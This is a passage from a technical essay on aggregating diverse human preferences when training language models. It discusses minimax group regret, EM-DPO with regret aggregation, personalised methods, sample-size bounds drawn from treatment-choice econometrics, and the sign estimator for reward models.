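$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{s\,a^{\alpha}}{(1-s)\,b^{\alpha}}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As α grows, the group shares matter less and the right side approaches $a/b$. The limit is minimax group regret, which minimizes the largest group regret and gives $q=a/(a+b)=0.25$.

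| Criterion | Probability of A | Majority's regret | Minority's regret | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| α = 2 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| α = 3 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Largest group regret | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Minimax group regret benefits the majority here. Always giving B is best on average but leaves all the regret with the majority, so minimising the largest group regret moves the policy towards A. This reduces each majority member's regret by 0.25 and raises each minority member's by 0.75. Developers who adopt minimax group regret to protect minorities should check which group bears the regret under the average-maximising policy.

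The value of α also determines how much a group's size matters. If 99% of users gained 1 from A and 1% lost 3, minimax group regret would still give A only 25% of the time, even though A is better by 0.96 on average. With α = 2, the policy would give A 92% of the time. This seems a strong reason to prefer a moderate α when some groups are tiny or when the developers aren't sure that a small group exists.

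With equal stakes, the α = 2 rule reduces to $q=s$, the proportional rule of Kim and colleagues, under which each group's favourite response appears in proportion to the group's size. Kim and colleagues criticise standard training and Nash learning partly because, without a drift penalty, the policy flips from one response to the other when support shifts from just under to just over half of raters. The α = 2 rule changes the policy smoothly, and unlike the proportional rule it accounts for unequal stakes. In the 70/30 example, the proportional rule gives A 70% of the time, and the previous section's rule for ambiguous stakes gives it 60%. Both figures are far above 21% because neither rule uses the size of the minority's loss.

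Regret aversion can change which response the planner picks even when developers rule out lotteries. With α = 2, the planner picks A if $s\,a^2$ is larger than $(1-s)\,b^2$, and B if it is smaller. If 80% of the population gain 1 from A and 20% lose 3, A has the higher average utility, but the planner picks B because $s\,a^2$ is 0.8 and $(1-s)\,b^2$ is 1.8. With these gains and losses, the planner picks B whenever the minority is more than 10% of the population, compared with more than 25% under average utility.

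Two reanalyses of real trials suggest that such conflicts are common among people who look alike to the planner. In data on 9,223 applicants to a US job-training programme, Kitagawa and colleagues let the rule depend only on education and earlier earnings. For applicants in the highest bracket of both, one estimate of the average effect was a gain of $41 in earnings over 30 months and another was a loss of $3,361, so the mean-welfare rule could treat everyone or no one depending on the estimate. The α = 2 rule treated 63% of them. In a trial of aspirin with 18,304 stroke patients, a mean-welfare rule based only on age would treat everyone, while the α = 2 rule treated between 25% and 75% of patients at most ages. These fractions depend on estimated effects for many small groups, so some of the apparent conflict may be noise.

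### Maximin and minimax group regret

Maximin over groups and minimax group regret can recommend different policies. Maximin over gains keeps whichever response is the baseline, so in the 70/30 example it never gives A if we measure gains over B and always gives A if we measure them over A. Minimax group regret gives A 25% of the time with either baseline.

The summary-length example shows a difference that does not depend on the baseline. Group 1 gets a utility of 4 from a long summary, group 2 gets 4 from a short one, and every group gets 1 from a medium one. All other utilities are zero.

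| Policy | Utilities of groups 1, 2, 3 | Regrets of groups 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always medium | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Short or long, half the time each | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |

Maximin picks medium because everyone gets at least 1. Minimax group regret mixes short and long equally and never uses medium, because moving a share $m$ of responses to medium would raise the regret of groups 1 and 2 to $2+m$. Any α above 1 gives the same mixture, so even slight regret aversion yields the coin toss that Diamond recommends in his objection to Harsanyi. With α = 1, always writing short summaries would be just as good as the mixture.

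Group 3 can fairly complain that it never gets the only length it likes. Its regret stays below the others' only because it had less to gain. A planner could instead give every group the same fraction of its best utility. That policy writes medium summaries 40% of the time and short and long ones 30% each, which gives every group 40% of its best. But these fractions require a utility scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't supply. Minimax group regret requires only a common unit, but the policy it selects depends heavily on that unit. If one unit of group 3's utility were worth ten of the others', it would choose medium 73% of the time.

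The two criteria also protect different people. Kitagawa and colleagues point out that groups with equal welfare can have very unequal regret, and groups with equal regret can have very unequal welfare. They recommend regret to a planner who wants to support each group to its full potential and avoid hurting any of them considerably. A rich minority that loses 3 units has the same regret as a poor one that loses 3 units, so regret aversion does not give priority to the worse off.

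### Sorting raters into types and training a policy for each

Chidambaram and colleagues apply minimax group regret directly in preference training. The first of their method's two stages, EM-DPO, finds rater types without labels. It combines direct preference optimisation with expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for data from several unknown sources. The developers choose the number of types $K$ and must know which comparisons come from the same rater.

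The procedure alternates between two steps. In the first, it calculates the probability that rater $i$ belongs to type $k$, given the current policies:

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{s_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice }j\text{ of rater }i)}{\sum_{l} s_l\prod_j P_l(\text{choice }j\text{ of rater }i)}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share, and $P_k$ is the probability of the rater's choice under type $k$'s policy. If the procedure had already found the two types in the 70/30 example, a rater who picks B once would have a 60% probability of belonging to the minority, and one who picks B in three comparisons with the same stakes would have a 95% probability.

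In the second step, the procedure sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities and retrains every type's policy on all comparisons, counting rater $i$'s choices with weight $\gamma_{ik}$. A rater whose type is uncertain thus contributes to several policies, whereas MaxMin-RLHF assigns each rater wholly to one type. The researchers repeat the two steps five times in their experiments. If all policies started out identical and each rater's weights were equal across types, the policies would stay identical, so the researchers start from a rough clustering of raters. They warn that the result can depend on this start. With only one two-way choice per rater, the types may not be identifiable.

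Splitting raters into types leaves less data for the small types. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) finds that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. Its alternative learns traits shared by the groups' judgments and improves win rates by up to 20%. EM-DPO can also share parameters between types, which should help small types in the same way.

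### Combining the policies by minimax regret

The second stage, MinMax Regret Aggregation, produces a single policy for users of unknown type. It needs no separate reward models, because a trained policy already implies a score for each response. With τ as the strength of the drift penalty, type $k$'s score and its regret under a common policy π are

$$r_k(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad R_k(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r_k],$$

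where both expectations also average over prompts. These scores lack a meaningful zero for each prompt, but any constant cancels in $R_k$. The maximin objective of MaxMin-RLHF has no such protection.

The exact objective is

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{w}\;\sum_k w_k\Big([R_k(\pi)]^+ +\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big),$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]^+$ replaces negative regret with zero. Regret can be negative because each type's own policy gives up some reward to stay close to the starting model, so a policy that drifts further may score higher.

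The algorithm for this objective works as follows:

1. Generate responses from each type's policy and calculate their average score for that type.
2. Generate responses from the common policy and score them for every type, which gives each type's regret.
3. Multiply each type's weight by $e^{\eta R_k}$, where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Change the common policy to lower the weighted sum of regrets and the drift penalty, then return to step 2.

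The 70/30 example shows why this leads to a mixture. If there is no drift penalty and the policy always gives the response with the lower weighted regret, it gives B until the majority's weight exceeds 75%, then switches to A. Each round with B adds η to the logarithm of the majority's weight, and each round with A adds 3η to the logarithm of the minority's. The weights stay near the switching point only if the policy gives B three times as often as A, so the policy averaged over many rounds gives A 25% of the time.

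The exact algorithm takes a lot of compute because every update in step 2 requires new text and scores from all $K$ policies. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore describe a lightweight approximation, which gives rater $i$ the weight $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$ and runs ordinary direct preference optimisation on the weighted comparisons. After a few hundred batches, it calculates the regrets and updates the type weights. The guarantee for the exact objective doesn't apply to this approximation, because its policy update fits choices instead of lowering regret.

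A third version picks one of the types' own policies at random for each answer instead of training a common model. It solves a small zero-sum game to find the probabilities that minimise the largest regret. This method is guaranteed to converge, but it can only mix the types' own policies, which may rarely produce a response that is everyone's second choice.

A related method by Ramesh and colleagues also multiplies group weights by an exponential, but uses prediction loss instead of regret. Brodkey and colleagues object that a low maximum loss can still leave a group far from the best it could have. Some groups are also harder to predict than others. In the 70/30 example, even perfect predictions leave an average loss of 0.58 for the majority and 0.19 for the minority, because majority raters choose less consistently. A method that raises weights with loss would therefore shift weight toward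 the majority even though it isn't badly served.

### Evidence for the lightweight version

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO and the lightweight aggregation with Mistral 7B. In the first test, 1,500 simulated raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 opinion-poll questions, with answers drawn from the real distribution in their country. The second test used the three synthetic personalities described earlier, two of which are exact opposites. The researchers set $K$ to 4 in both tests. They compared the aggregated policy with ordinary direct preference optimisation on all the data and with uniform sampling, which uses each type's policy equally often.

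| Regret of | Lightweight aggregation | Ordinary training | Uniform sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion polls, type 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.84 |
| Opinion polls, type 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 |
| Opinion polls, type 3 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Opinion polls, type 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalities, type 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
| Personalities, type 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| Personalities, type 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
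| Personalities, type 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

The largest regret was 46% lower than under ordinary training in the first test and 17% lower in the second, although one other type did slightly worse in the second. Uniform sampling did worst in both tests, so mixing policies equally is not a safe default.

I would not put much weight on the exact sizes. The second test reports regrets for four types although there were only three personalities, so it must measure regret for the types that EM-DPO found. Those types were poor matches for the two opposite personalities, since the best type policies predicted these personalities' choices with only 58% accuracy. Low regret for a learned type is therefore weak evidence of low regret for the real group.

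It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the group weights. When all types have equal weight, every rater counts the same, so the lightweight version starts as ordinary training. With the reported step size of 0.01, a type with a regret of 3 gains only about 3% in weight per round relative to a type with none. Even if this accumulated over all 20 rounds, its relative weight would grow only by a factor of 1.8. The reported settings also amount to 160,000 training comparisons, more than three passes over the 48,000 in the opinion data. The type policies had one pass, and if ordinary training did too, longer training could explain part of the improvement.

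The type policies added little accuracy on the opinion data. Compared with the ordinary model, the best type policy for each country was 2.9 percentage points more accurate at predicting British choices and 1.3 points more accurate for Pakistani choices, but 1.7 points less accurate for Indonesian choices and 0.7 points less accurate for Mexican choices. The natural next experiment would run the exact objective with known types and measure regret with the utilities used to simulate the raters.

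### What a mixed policy means for one user

Under the 25% policy, a quarter of minority users receive A and lose 3 units each, while the rest lose nothing. The group's average regret of 0.75 is each minority user's expected loss before the model answers, but no user loses that amount.

Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, distinguishes equal treatment ex ante from equal treatment ex post. A lottery treats equals equally ex ante, since everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but unequally ex post, since people receive different treatments. Democracies usually insist on equal treatment ex post. For example, people with identical incomes, deductions and exemptions owe the same US federal income tax. But the United States also accepts random tax audits, random calls for jury service and a lottery for immigration visas.

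The case for mixing depends on which view the developers take. Suppose they square each person's actual loss instead of the group's expected loss. In the 70/30 example, the average is then

$$0.7\,(1-q)\times 1^2+0.3\,q\times 3^2=0.7+2q,$$

which is lowest at $q=0$. This expression is a straight line in $q$, so a lottery can never beat the better of the two responses. The argument for mixing therefore needs either a concern for groups as such or a belief that a fair chance has value in itself.

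The average is more meaningful when use is repeated, as in the coin toss between short and long summaries. This reasoning works for style, where small annoyances add up but small pleasures offset them, but not for a single piece of bad medical advice. Kitagawa and colleagues suggest that a planner who cannot split a treatment may read the fraction as a probabilistic recommendation. A developer could also read a fraction far from both 0 and 1 as a warning that the prompt needs a better answer than A or B.

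Developers can also spread regret across prompts without randomising on any of them. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, the majority gains 1 from A and the minority loses 3. On the second, the majority gains 3 from A and the minority loses 1. Minimising the maximum group regret on each prompt separately leaves both groups with an average regret of 0.75. Always giving B on the first and A on the second lowers that average to 0.5 for both, because each group gets its preferred response on the prompt where it has more at stake. MinMax Regret Aggregation allows such trades because it averages regret over prompts. However, a severe loss on one important prompt can then be outweighed by many small gains elsewhere.

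### Telling the groups apart after all

Choosing responses by lottery works much worse than knowing which type of user is asking. Brodkey and colleagues give the simplest case, with two equally common types that each get a utility of 1 from their own favourite response and 0 from the other's. Every policy that ignores type yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each type its favourite yields 1. In the 70/30 example, giving each type its preferred response removes all regret and raises average utility by 0.7 compared with always giving B.

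Even a rough guess at a user's type helps. If the model guesses correctly 90% of the time and answers accordingly, the majority's regret is 0.1 and the minority's is 0.3. At 75% accuracy, the figures are 0.25 and 0.75, so the minority does as well as under the 25% lottery and the majority does much better. Below 75%, the minority would be better off with the lottery, because a wrong guess causes its members three times as much regret as it causes members of the majority.

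Real users belong to many groups at once. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics would take up to 1,024 policies, most with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues' method, GLHF, keeps one lottery over responses and one weight for each group, and gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. After each comparison, it shifts the lotteries of all the rater's groups towards the winner and raises the weights of those groups whose lotteries would have beaten the current mixture. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

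With enough comparisons, every group provably attains at least the share of its best achievable welfare that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. At a sensitivity of 5, this share is about 40%. The number of groups hardly affects how much data the method needs, but a group one tenth the size requires about ten times as many raters in total for the same accuracy. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, no method can improve on the worst-case guarantee.

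In their coffee experiment, serving the four coffees at random gave the worst-served of six overlapping groups a ratio of 1.12, compared with 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for Nash learning. Learning one policy for everyone had raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. GLHF had a ratio of 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74. The ratio for random choice was high partly because two of the explanations were wrong. The researchers deliberately included groups with unusual preferences, so the benefit for arbitrary groups may be smaller.

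Personalisation can also be applied at the reinforcement learning stage. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) changes a common training algorithm to learn distinct preferences without collapsing towards the majority's. It reports faster convergence and higher average reward than the standard version.

Knowing a user's type doesn't always justify using it. Coyne's distinction between the roles of raters applies here too. Users may reasonably get different tones, but a group's beliefs about medicine don't justify giving its members different medication dosages. Inferring someone's income or religion from their messages can be intrusive even when it improves the answers. Asking is often simpler. A chatbot can find out whether a user wants a short or a long summary with one extra question.

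### Finding a response that serves both groups

A government may have only two treatments, but a language model can write a third response. In the 70/30 example, every lottery between A and B leaves regrets that satisfy

$$\text{majority's regret}+\tfrac13\times\text{minority's regret}=1.$$

If this sum is below 1 for a new response, both groups are better off with that response than with some lottery. Suppose a response C has a regret of 0.3 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority. The sum is 0.5, and both groups prefer C to the 25% lottery. In the college-admissions example, C could be the usual advice with one sentence about the Pell Grant at the end. Most users would spend a few more seconds reading, and low-income students would still get the information they need.

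A compromise can also be worse than alternating between the groups' favourites. Medium summaries give groups 1 and 2 a quarter of the value of their favourites, while alternating between short and long gives them half. These groups would prefer medium only if it were worth more than 2 to them. Compromise therefore works when people hardly mind small departures from their ideal, as may be the case with a slightly longer answer, but not when anything other than their favourite is nearly worthless to them. Before using a lottery, developers can test this by asking raters of each type to compare the compromise with both favourites.

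## Learning the rule from a finite sample of raters

The policies in the previous section require developers to know what each group gains or loses. In practice, they ask a limited number of raters about a limited number of prompts, and an unlucky sample can lead them to choose the wrong policy. Sampling regret is the welfare they can expect to lose this way. Econometricians have worked out how fast it falls as the sample grows, mostly for trials of social programmes. A few researchers have proved similar results for preference data.

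### Empirical welfare maximisation

Much of this work builds on a method that Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, call empirical welfare maximisation. It has three steps:

1. Fix a class $\mathcal G$ of permitted rules before looking at the data. Each rule is a set $G$ of covariate values, and it treats the people whose covariates lie in $G$.
2. Estimate the welfare of every rule in the class from the trial:
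$$W_n(G)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac{Y_iD_i}{e(X_i)}\mathbf 1\{X_i\in G\}+\frac{Y_i(1-D_i)}{1-e(X_i)}\mathbf 1\{X_i\notin G\}\right].$$
3. Choose the rule $\hat G$ with the highest estimate.

Here $Y_i$ is person $i$'s outcome, $D_i$ is 1 if the person received the treatment in the trial and 0 otherwise, and $e(X_i)$ is the probability of receiving the treatment. If the trial treated half the people, each treated person counts twice, to make up for similar people whose outcome under treatment nobody observed.

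Suppose the job centre runs a trial with 400 clients and the following numbers find work.

| | Took the course | Usual service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No diploma | 78 of 100 | 52 of 100 |
| Diploma | 43 of 100 | 49 of 100 |

The estimated employment rate is 50.5% if the centre trains nobody, 60.5% if it trains everybody and 63.5% if it trains only clients without a diploma. The method picks the last rule, or "train everybody" if the class excludes rules that use diplomas.

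Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that, whatever the population, the sampling regret is at most

$$C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant, $M$ is the width of the range of outcomes and κ is the smallest probability with which the trial assigned either option. The number $v$, known as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how rich the class is. It is the largest number of covariate values that the rules can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. For rules that apply a cutoff to a linear score of $d$ covariates, $v$ is $d+1$. Halving the bound takes four times as many people.

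Tetenov (2017) sketches the proof in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*. The chosen rule performs at least as well in the sample as the truly best rule. It can be worse in reality only if its estimated performance is too high or the best rule's is too low, so the loss is at most twice the largest estimation error in the class. A richer class contains more rules that might look good by luck, so this largest error grows with $v$.

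No other method can beat this rate in every population. A population might contain $v$ kinds of people, each with a treatment effect of either γ or −γ. The sample contains about $n/v$ people of each kind, so the noise in each estimated effect is roughly $\sqrt{v/n}$. If γ is about that size, every method will get many of the signs wrong.

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied the method to 11,204 applicants to a US job-training programme. Treating everyone raised earnings over 30 months by an estimated $1,157 per applicant. The best linear rule based on education and earlier earnings treated 90% of applicants and raised earnings by an estimated $1,408, with a 95% confidence interval from $592 to $2,225. Net of a $774 cost per person treated, the interval included zero. So even a large trial can leave a lot of uncertainty about a rule with only two covariates.

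### Why the benchmark is the best permitted rule

The bound compares the chosen rule with the best rule in the class, which may be worse than the best possible rule. Sun (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints*, explains that this comparison avoids a negative result by Stoye. When covariates are continuous, the sample contains almost nobody exactly like the next person, so if any rule is allowed and nothing links people with different covariates, the largest regret never shrinks as the sample grows. Prompts raise the same problem, because nearly every new prompt differs from those raters have seen. Developers therefore have to assume some connection between prompts, which they do by choosing the class of rules.

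Tetenov adds a practical reason. Public rules often have to be simple enough to explain, and some rules, such as one that treats the rich but not the poor, are unacceptable whatever the data show. It therefore makes little sense to judge a method by whether it finds a rule that nobody could use.

However, a planner can make sampling regret look small by choosing a class that is too narrow. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan therefore consider a series of increasingly rich classes $\mathcal G_1,\mathcal G_2,\dots$ within a larger class $\mathcal G$, and split the loss from using class $k$ into two parts:

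$$\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[W^*_{\mathcal G_k}-W(\hat G_k)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{W^*_{\mathcal G}-W^*_{\mathcal G_k}}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

A richer class of rules usually increases the loss from estimating the best rule on finite data and reduces the loss from leaving better rules out of the class. Penalised welfare maximisation finds the rule with the highest estimated welfare in each class, subtracts a penalty for the risk of overfitting from that estimate, and picks the rule with the highest result. It provably does almost as well as if the planner had known the right class in advance.

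Developers face an analogous trade-off when they choose the size of a reward model. However, the bound is of little use for large neural networks, because with billions of parameters $v$ is so large that the bound typically exceeds the whole range of possible utilities. Yet such models often generalise well in practice.

### Data from outside a trial

Researchers know the treatment probabilities in a trial but not in records of ordinary practice. Susan Athey and Stefan Wager obtained a bound of the same order for such records in *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017). In the simplest case, where the recorded covariates account for who received the treatment, they estimate each person's gain by the score

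$$\hat\Gamma_i=\hat m_1(X_i)-\hat m_0(X_i)+\frac{D_i-\hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)\,(1-\hat e(X_i))}\big(Y_i-\hat m_{D_i}(X_i)\big).$$

The functions $\hat m_1$ and $\hat m_0$ predict outcomes with and without the treatment, and the last term uses the person's actual outcome to correct the prediction. Statisticians call the score doubly robust because errors in either the predicted outcomes or the estimated probabilities $\hat e$ do little harm if the other is accurate. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations*, the approach can also work when people's own choices affect who gets treated, as long as the data still identify the treatment's effect.

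The constant in this bound depends on how precisely one could estimate a rule's welfare. *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) shows that in a fixed population, regret can shrink faster than the estimation error, because the remaining mistakes concern people for whom the treatment makes little difference. Tetenov gives a typical rate of $(v/n)^{2/3}$ when few people have effects near zero and the class contains the best possible rule. The slower rate of $\sqrt{v/n}$ is still the right guarantee for a planner who knows nothing about the population, since for every sample size there is a population whose effects are just too small to detect.

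Developers who want to reuse ratings of an earlier model's responses can at least compute the probability that the model produced each response. But the probability of any particular long response is tiny, and the bound for known probabilities is proportional to 1/κ, so simple reweighting would need an enormous sample.

### How many raters a prompt needs

The simplest case has one prompt and two responses. Suppose $n$ raters could report exactly how much they gain from A over B, and these gains have standard deviation $s$. The obvious rule picks A if the average reported gain is positive. If the true average is $g$, the rule picks the wrong response with probability of about $\Phi(-|g|\sqrt n/s)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so its expected regret is

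$$|g|\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|g|\sqrt n}{s}\right).$$

A tiny gain costs little if the rule misses it, and a large gain is hard to miss. Regret is greatest in between, when $|g|$ is about $0.75\,s/\sqrt n$ and the rule errs 23% of the time. The largest expected regret is therefore about $0.17\,s/\sqrt n$. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, turn this around to find the sample that keeps it below a chosen limit ε:

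$$n=0.0289\,\frac{s^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the 70/30 example, $s$ is $4\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}$, or 1.83. The table gives the formula's values and the expected regret in the example, first with reported gains and then with a majority vote using one label per rater.

| Raters | Largest regret, reported gains | Regret in the example, reported gains | Regret in the example, majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
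| 5 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 39 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 243 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 971 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.19 |

With the three to five raters per pair in HelpSteer2, the largest regret would be between 0.14 and 0.18, almost as much as the 0.2 at stake in the example. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 39 raters per pair, or about 470,000 answers for a dataset with 12,000 pairs.

Ordinary labels weaken the calculation partly because they are noisy even when everyone has the same utilities. Near a tie, A's win rate is about $\tfrac12+\tfrac14g$ and a single label has a standard deviation of ½, so a label is as informative about the gain $g$ as a report of $g$ with a standard deviation of 2. Limiting the largest regret to 0.01 then takes about 1,160 labels, whereas one exact report of $g$ would be enough.

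The other problem is that labels can point to the wrong response. This happens in the example, where the majority vote's regret rises towards 0.2 as the developers buy more labels.

Few developers can afford dozens of raters for every prompt, but they can share information between prompts by fitting one model to all of them. If the rule is linear in 3,000 features of the prompt and responses, the sample must be large relative to 3,000, regardless of how many different prompts it contains. With $v = 3{,}000$ and $n = 300{,}000$ reported gains, $\sqrt{v/n}$ is 0.1, before multiplying by the range of utilities and the constant.

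### Hedging against an unlucky sample

The simple rule switches completely from one response to the other when the average gain crosses zero. Kitagawa and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has 100 successes and 99 failures. Each success counts as +1 and each failure as −1, so the rule treats everybody, but if one success had been a failure, it would treat nobody.

They propose minimising the largest expected squared regret. The expected square equals the square of expected regret plus the variance of regret between samples, so this criterion penalises rules that sometimes go badly wrong. The best rule for normally distributed averages gives A with probability

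$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.46\,t}},\qquad t=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{s},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average reported gain. In the example with 199 outcomes, it treats 54% of people, or 46% if one success becomes a failure.

In the chatbot example, suppose 10 of 39 sampled raters belong to the minority. The average gain is then −0.03, so the simple rule always gives B. With 9 minority raters, the average gain is +0.08, so the simple rule always gives A. The hedged rule gives A 44% of the time with 10 minority raters and 67% of the time with 9.

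Hedging makes large mistakes rarer but raises average regret. In one simulation, the treatment has a true effect of 1 and the planner sees a single measurement with a standard deviation of 1. The simple rule loses the full unit 16% of the time. The hedged rule loses more than 0.95 only 1.4% of the time, but its average regret is 0.21 instead of 0.16. To match the hedged rule's worst-case expected squared regret, the simple rule needs nearly 40% more data than the hedged rule, and a hypothesis test needs about twelve times as much data as the hedged rule.

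A policy trained with a drift penalty has the same logistic form. If the reward model's scores equalled the average reported gains and the starting model gave both responses equal probability, the trained policy would match the hedged rule when

$$\tau=\frac{s}{2.46\sqrt n}.$$

In the 70/30 example, this is 0.12 with 39 raters and 0.02 with 971. Developers who want the penalty to guard against sampling error should therefore weaken it as the sample grows. Ambiguous stakes and conflict between groups are also reasons to mix responses, but unlike sampling error, they remain even with unlimited data.

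### The sign estimator

The raters-per-prompt calculation requires reported gains, which developers rarely have. Aouad and colleagues instead assume that people disagree in a symmetric way, which lets them learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Their sign estimator changes only the reward model's loss function.

Let $X_i$ be the difference in features between the first and second response in comparison $i$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the rater chose the first and 0 otherwise. With linear utilities, the estimator looks for the vector θ of length 1 that minimises

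$$L_n(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(2Y_i-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(X_i^\top\theta).$$

Every comparison that θ orders the same way as the rater lowers the loss by $1/n$, and every other comparison raises it by $1/n$. The estimator therefore finds the vector that contradicts the fewest choices, regardless of how far apart the scores are. If the model could assign any score to each response, the estimator would be the Kemeny rule from voting theory. In the colour example it ranks blue first, whereas the pooled fit ranks red first.

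The symmetry assumption says that for every rater whose gain from a response is above average by some amount, another equally common rater's gain is below average by the same amount. Let $m$ be the average gain and $e$ a rater's deviation from it, so that the response wins with probability

$$g(m)=\mathbb E[\sigma(m+e)].$$

If $m=0$, the raters with deviations $e$ and $-e$ cancel out, because $\sigma(e)+\sigma(-e)=1$, and the response wins exactly half of its comparisons. Since $g$ increases with $m$, a response wins more than half exactly when its average gain is positive. The majority is then right about average utility on every pair, and the vector that agrees with the most choices is the average slope vector, up to its length. (Aouad and colleagues state the assumption for the utility of each response separately, but the proof needs it for the difference between two responses, which is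 slightly stronger.)

Symmetry holds if raters' slopes follow a normal distribution, a standard assumption in economists' models of choice. The pooled fit can fail even when the slopes are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues give an example with two features, which we'll call bluntness and length. Half of the raters have slopes of 2 for bluntness and −1 for length, and the other half have slopes of 0 and 1. The average slopes are 1 and 0, so length should not affect the score. If the feature differences are independent and normally distributed, the weights derived earlier imply that the pooled fit gives length about 23% as much weight as bluntness. With enough data, the sign estimator gives length no weight.

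The assumption fails in the 70/30 example. The average gain from A is −0.2, with majority raters 1.2 above it and minority raters 2.8 below. A wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator prefers A, as the pooled fit does, and fails to protect a small group with a lot to lose. In the version with many responses, the blunter response wins about 52% of comparisons, so the estimator also rewards bluntness. If half of the raters gained 1 from A and half lost 1.4, the average would still be −0.2, but the deviations would be symmetric. A would then win only 46% of comparisons, and both methods would correctly prefer B.

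### Its relation to maximum score and its rate of learning

The sign estimator is closely related to the maximum score estimator, which Manski introduced in 1975 to study individual choices. Maximum score also selects the coefficients that predict the most choices correctly. It requires the noise in people's choices to have a median of zero, but not to follow a particular distribution. If raters' deviations from the average are symmetric, they can count as part of that noise.

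Tetenov notes that empirical welfare maximisation with linear rules also resembles maximum score. It would maximise $\sum_i d_i\,\mathrm{sign}(X_i^\top\theta)$ if applied to raters' reported gains $d_i$. The sign estimator replaces each $d_i$ with +1 or −1 according to the rater's choice, so it needs symmetry to get average utility right.

Aouad and colleagues prove that, under symmetry and some conditions on the distributions of features and slopes, the angle between the estimated and true vectors shrinks roughly as $(d/n)^{1/3}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Halving the angle takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most standard estimators. The rate is slow because only comparisons that fall between two candidate vectors help to choose between them. If the angle between the candidates is $\alpha$, the share of such comparisons is proportional to $\alpha$. The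 expected difference in the candidates' losses is then about $\alpha^2$ and the noise is about $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$, so the difference exceeds the noise only when $\alpha$ is larger than about $n^{-1/3}$.

Sampling regret should fall faster than α, like $\alpha^2$, or $n^{-2/3}$, because the estimated vector misorders a share of pairs proportional to α, and the two responses in those pairs differ in average utility by an amount that is also roughly proportional to α. This matches the faster rate that Tetenov gives for treatment rules. Earlier general methods for this problem learn at rates such as $n^{-1/d}$, which are too slow to be useful with thousands of features.

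Finding the exact minimum of the sign loss is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sign function with the smooth curve $2\sigma(\lambda z)-1$ and adjust λ during training so that the curve approximates the sign function. They warn against the usual shortcut of replacing the sign loss with a convex function, because the obvious choice, the logistic loss, would bring back the pooled fit.

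### Tests on simulated and real raters

The test described earlier, with 200 simulated people, used 2,880 features from an open-weight language model to represent each response. It compared both estimators with the true average of the simulated people's utilities, and was then repeated with more variance between people.

| Variance of utilities between people | Angular error, pooled fit | Angular error, sign estimator | Misordered pairs, pooled fit | Misordered pairs, sign estimator |
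| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

An error of 41.6 degrees is still large, and would misorder 23% of the pairs if they differed in random directions. It actually misorders only 8.2%, probably because most pairs differ mainly in directions on which the estimated and true vectors agree.

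The estimator also did better than the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm, which uses rater identities to sort people into groups. That algorithm improved on the pooled fit with two groups, but did worse with three or five groups than with two, perhaps because each group had less data. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the estimator can tolerate some asymmetry.

The test was favourable in two respects. On average, two random personas differed by only 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given response, so few can have had stakes as lopsided as those in the 70/30 example. The true utilities were also linear in the features the estimators used, which ruled out errors from a wrong utility model.

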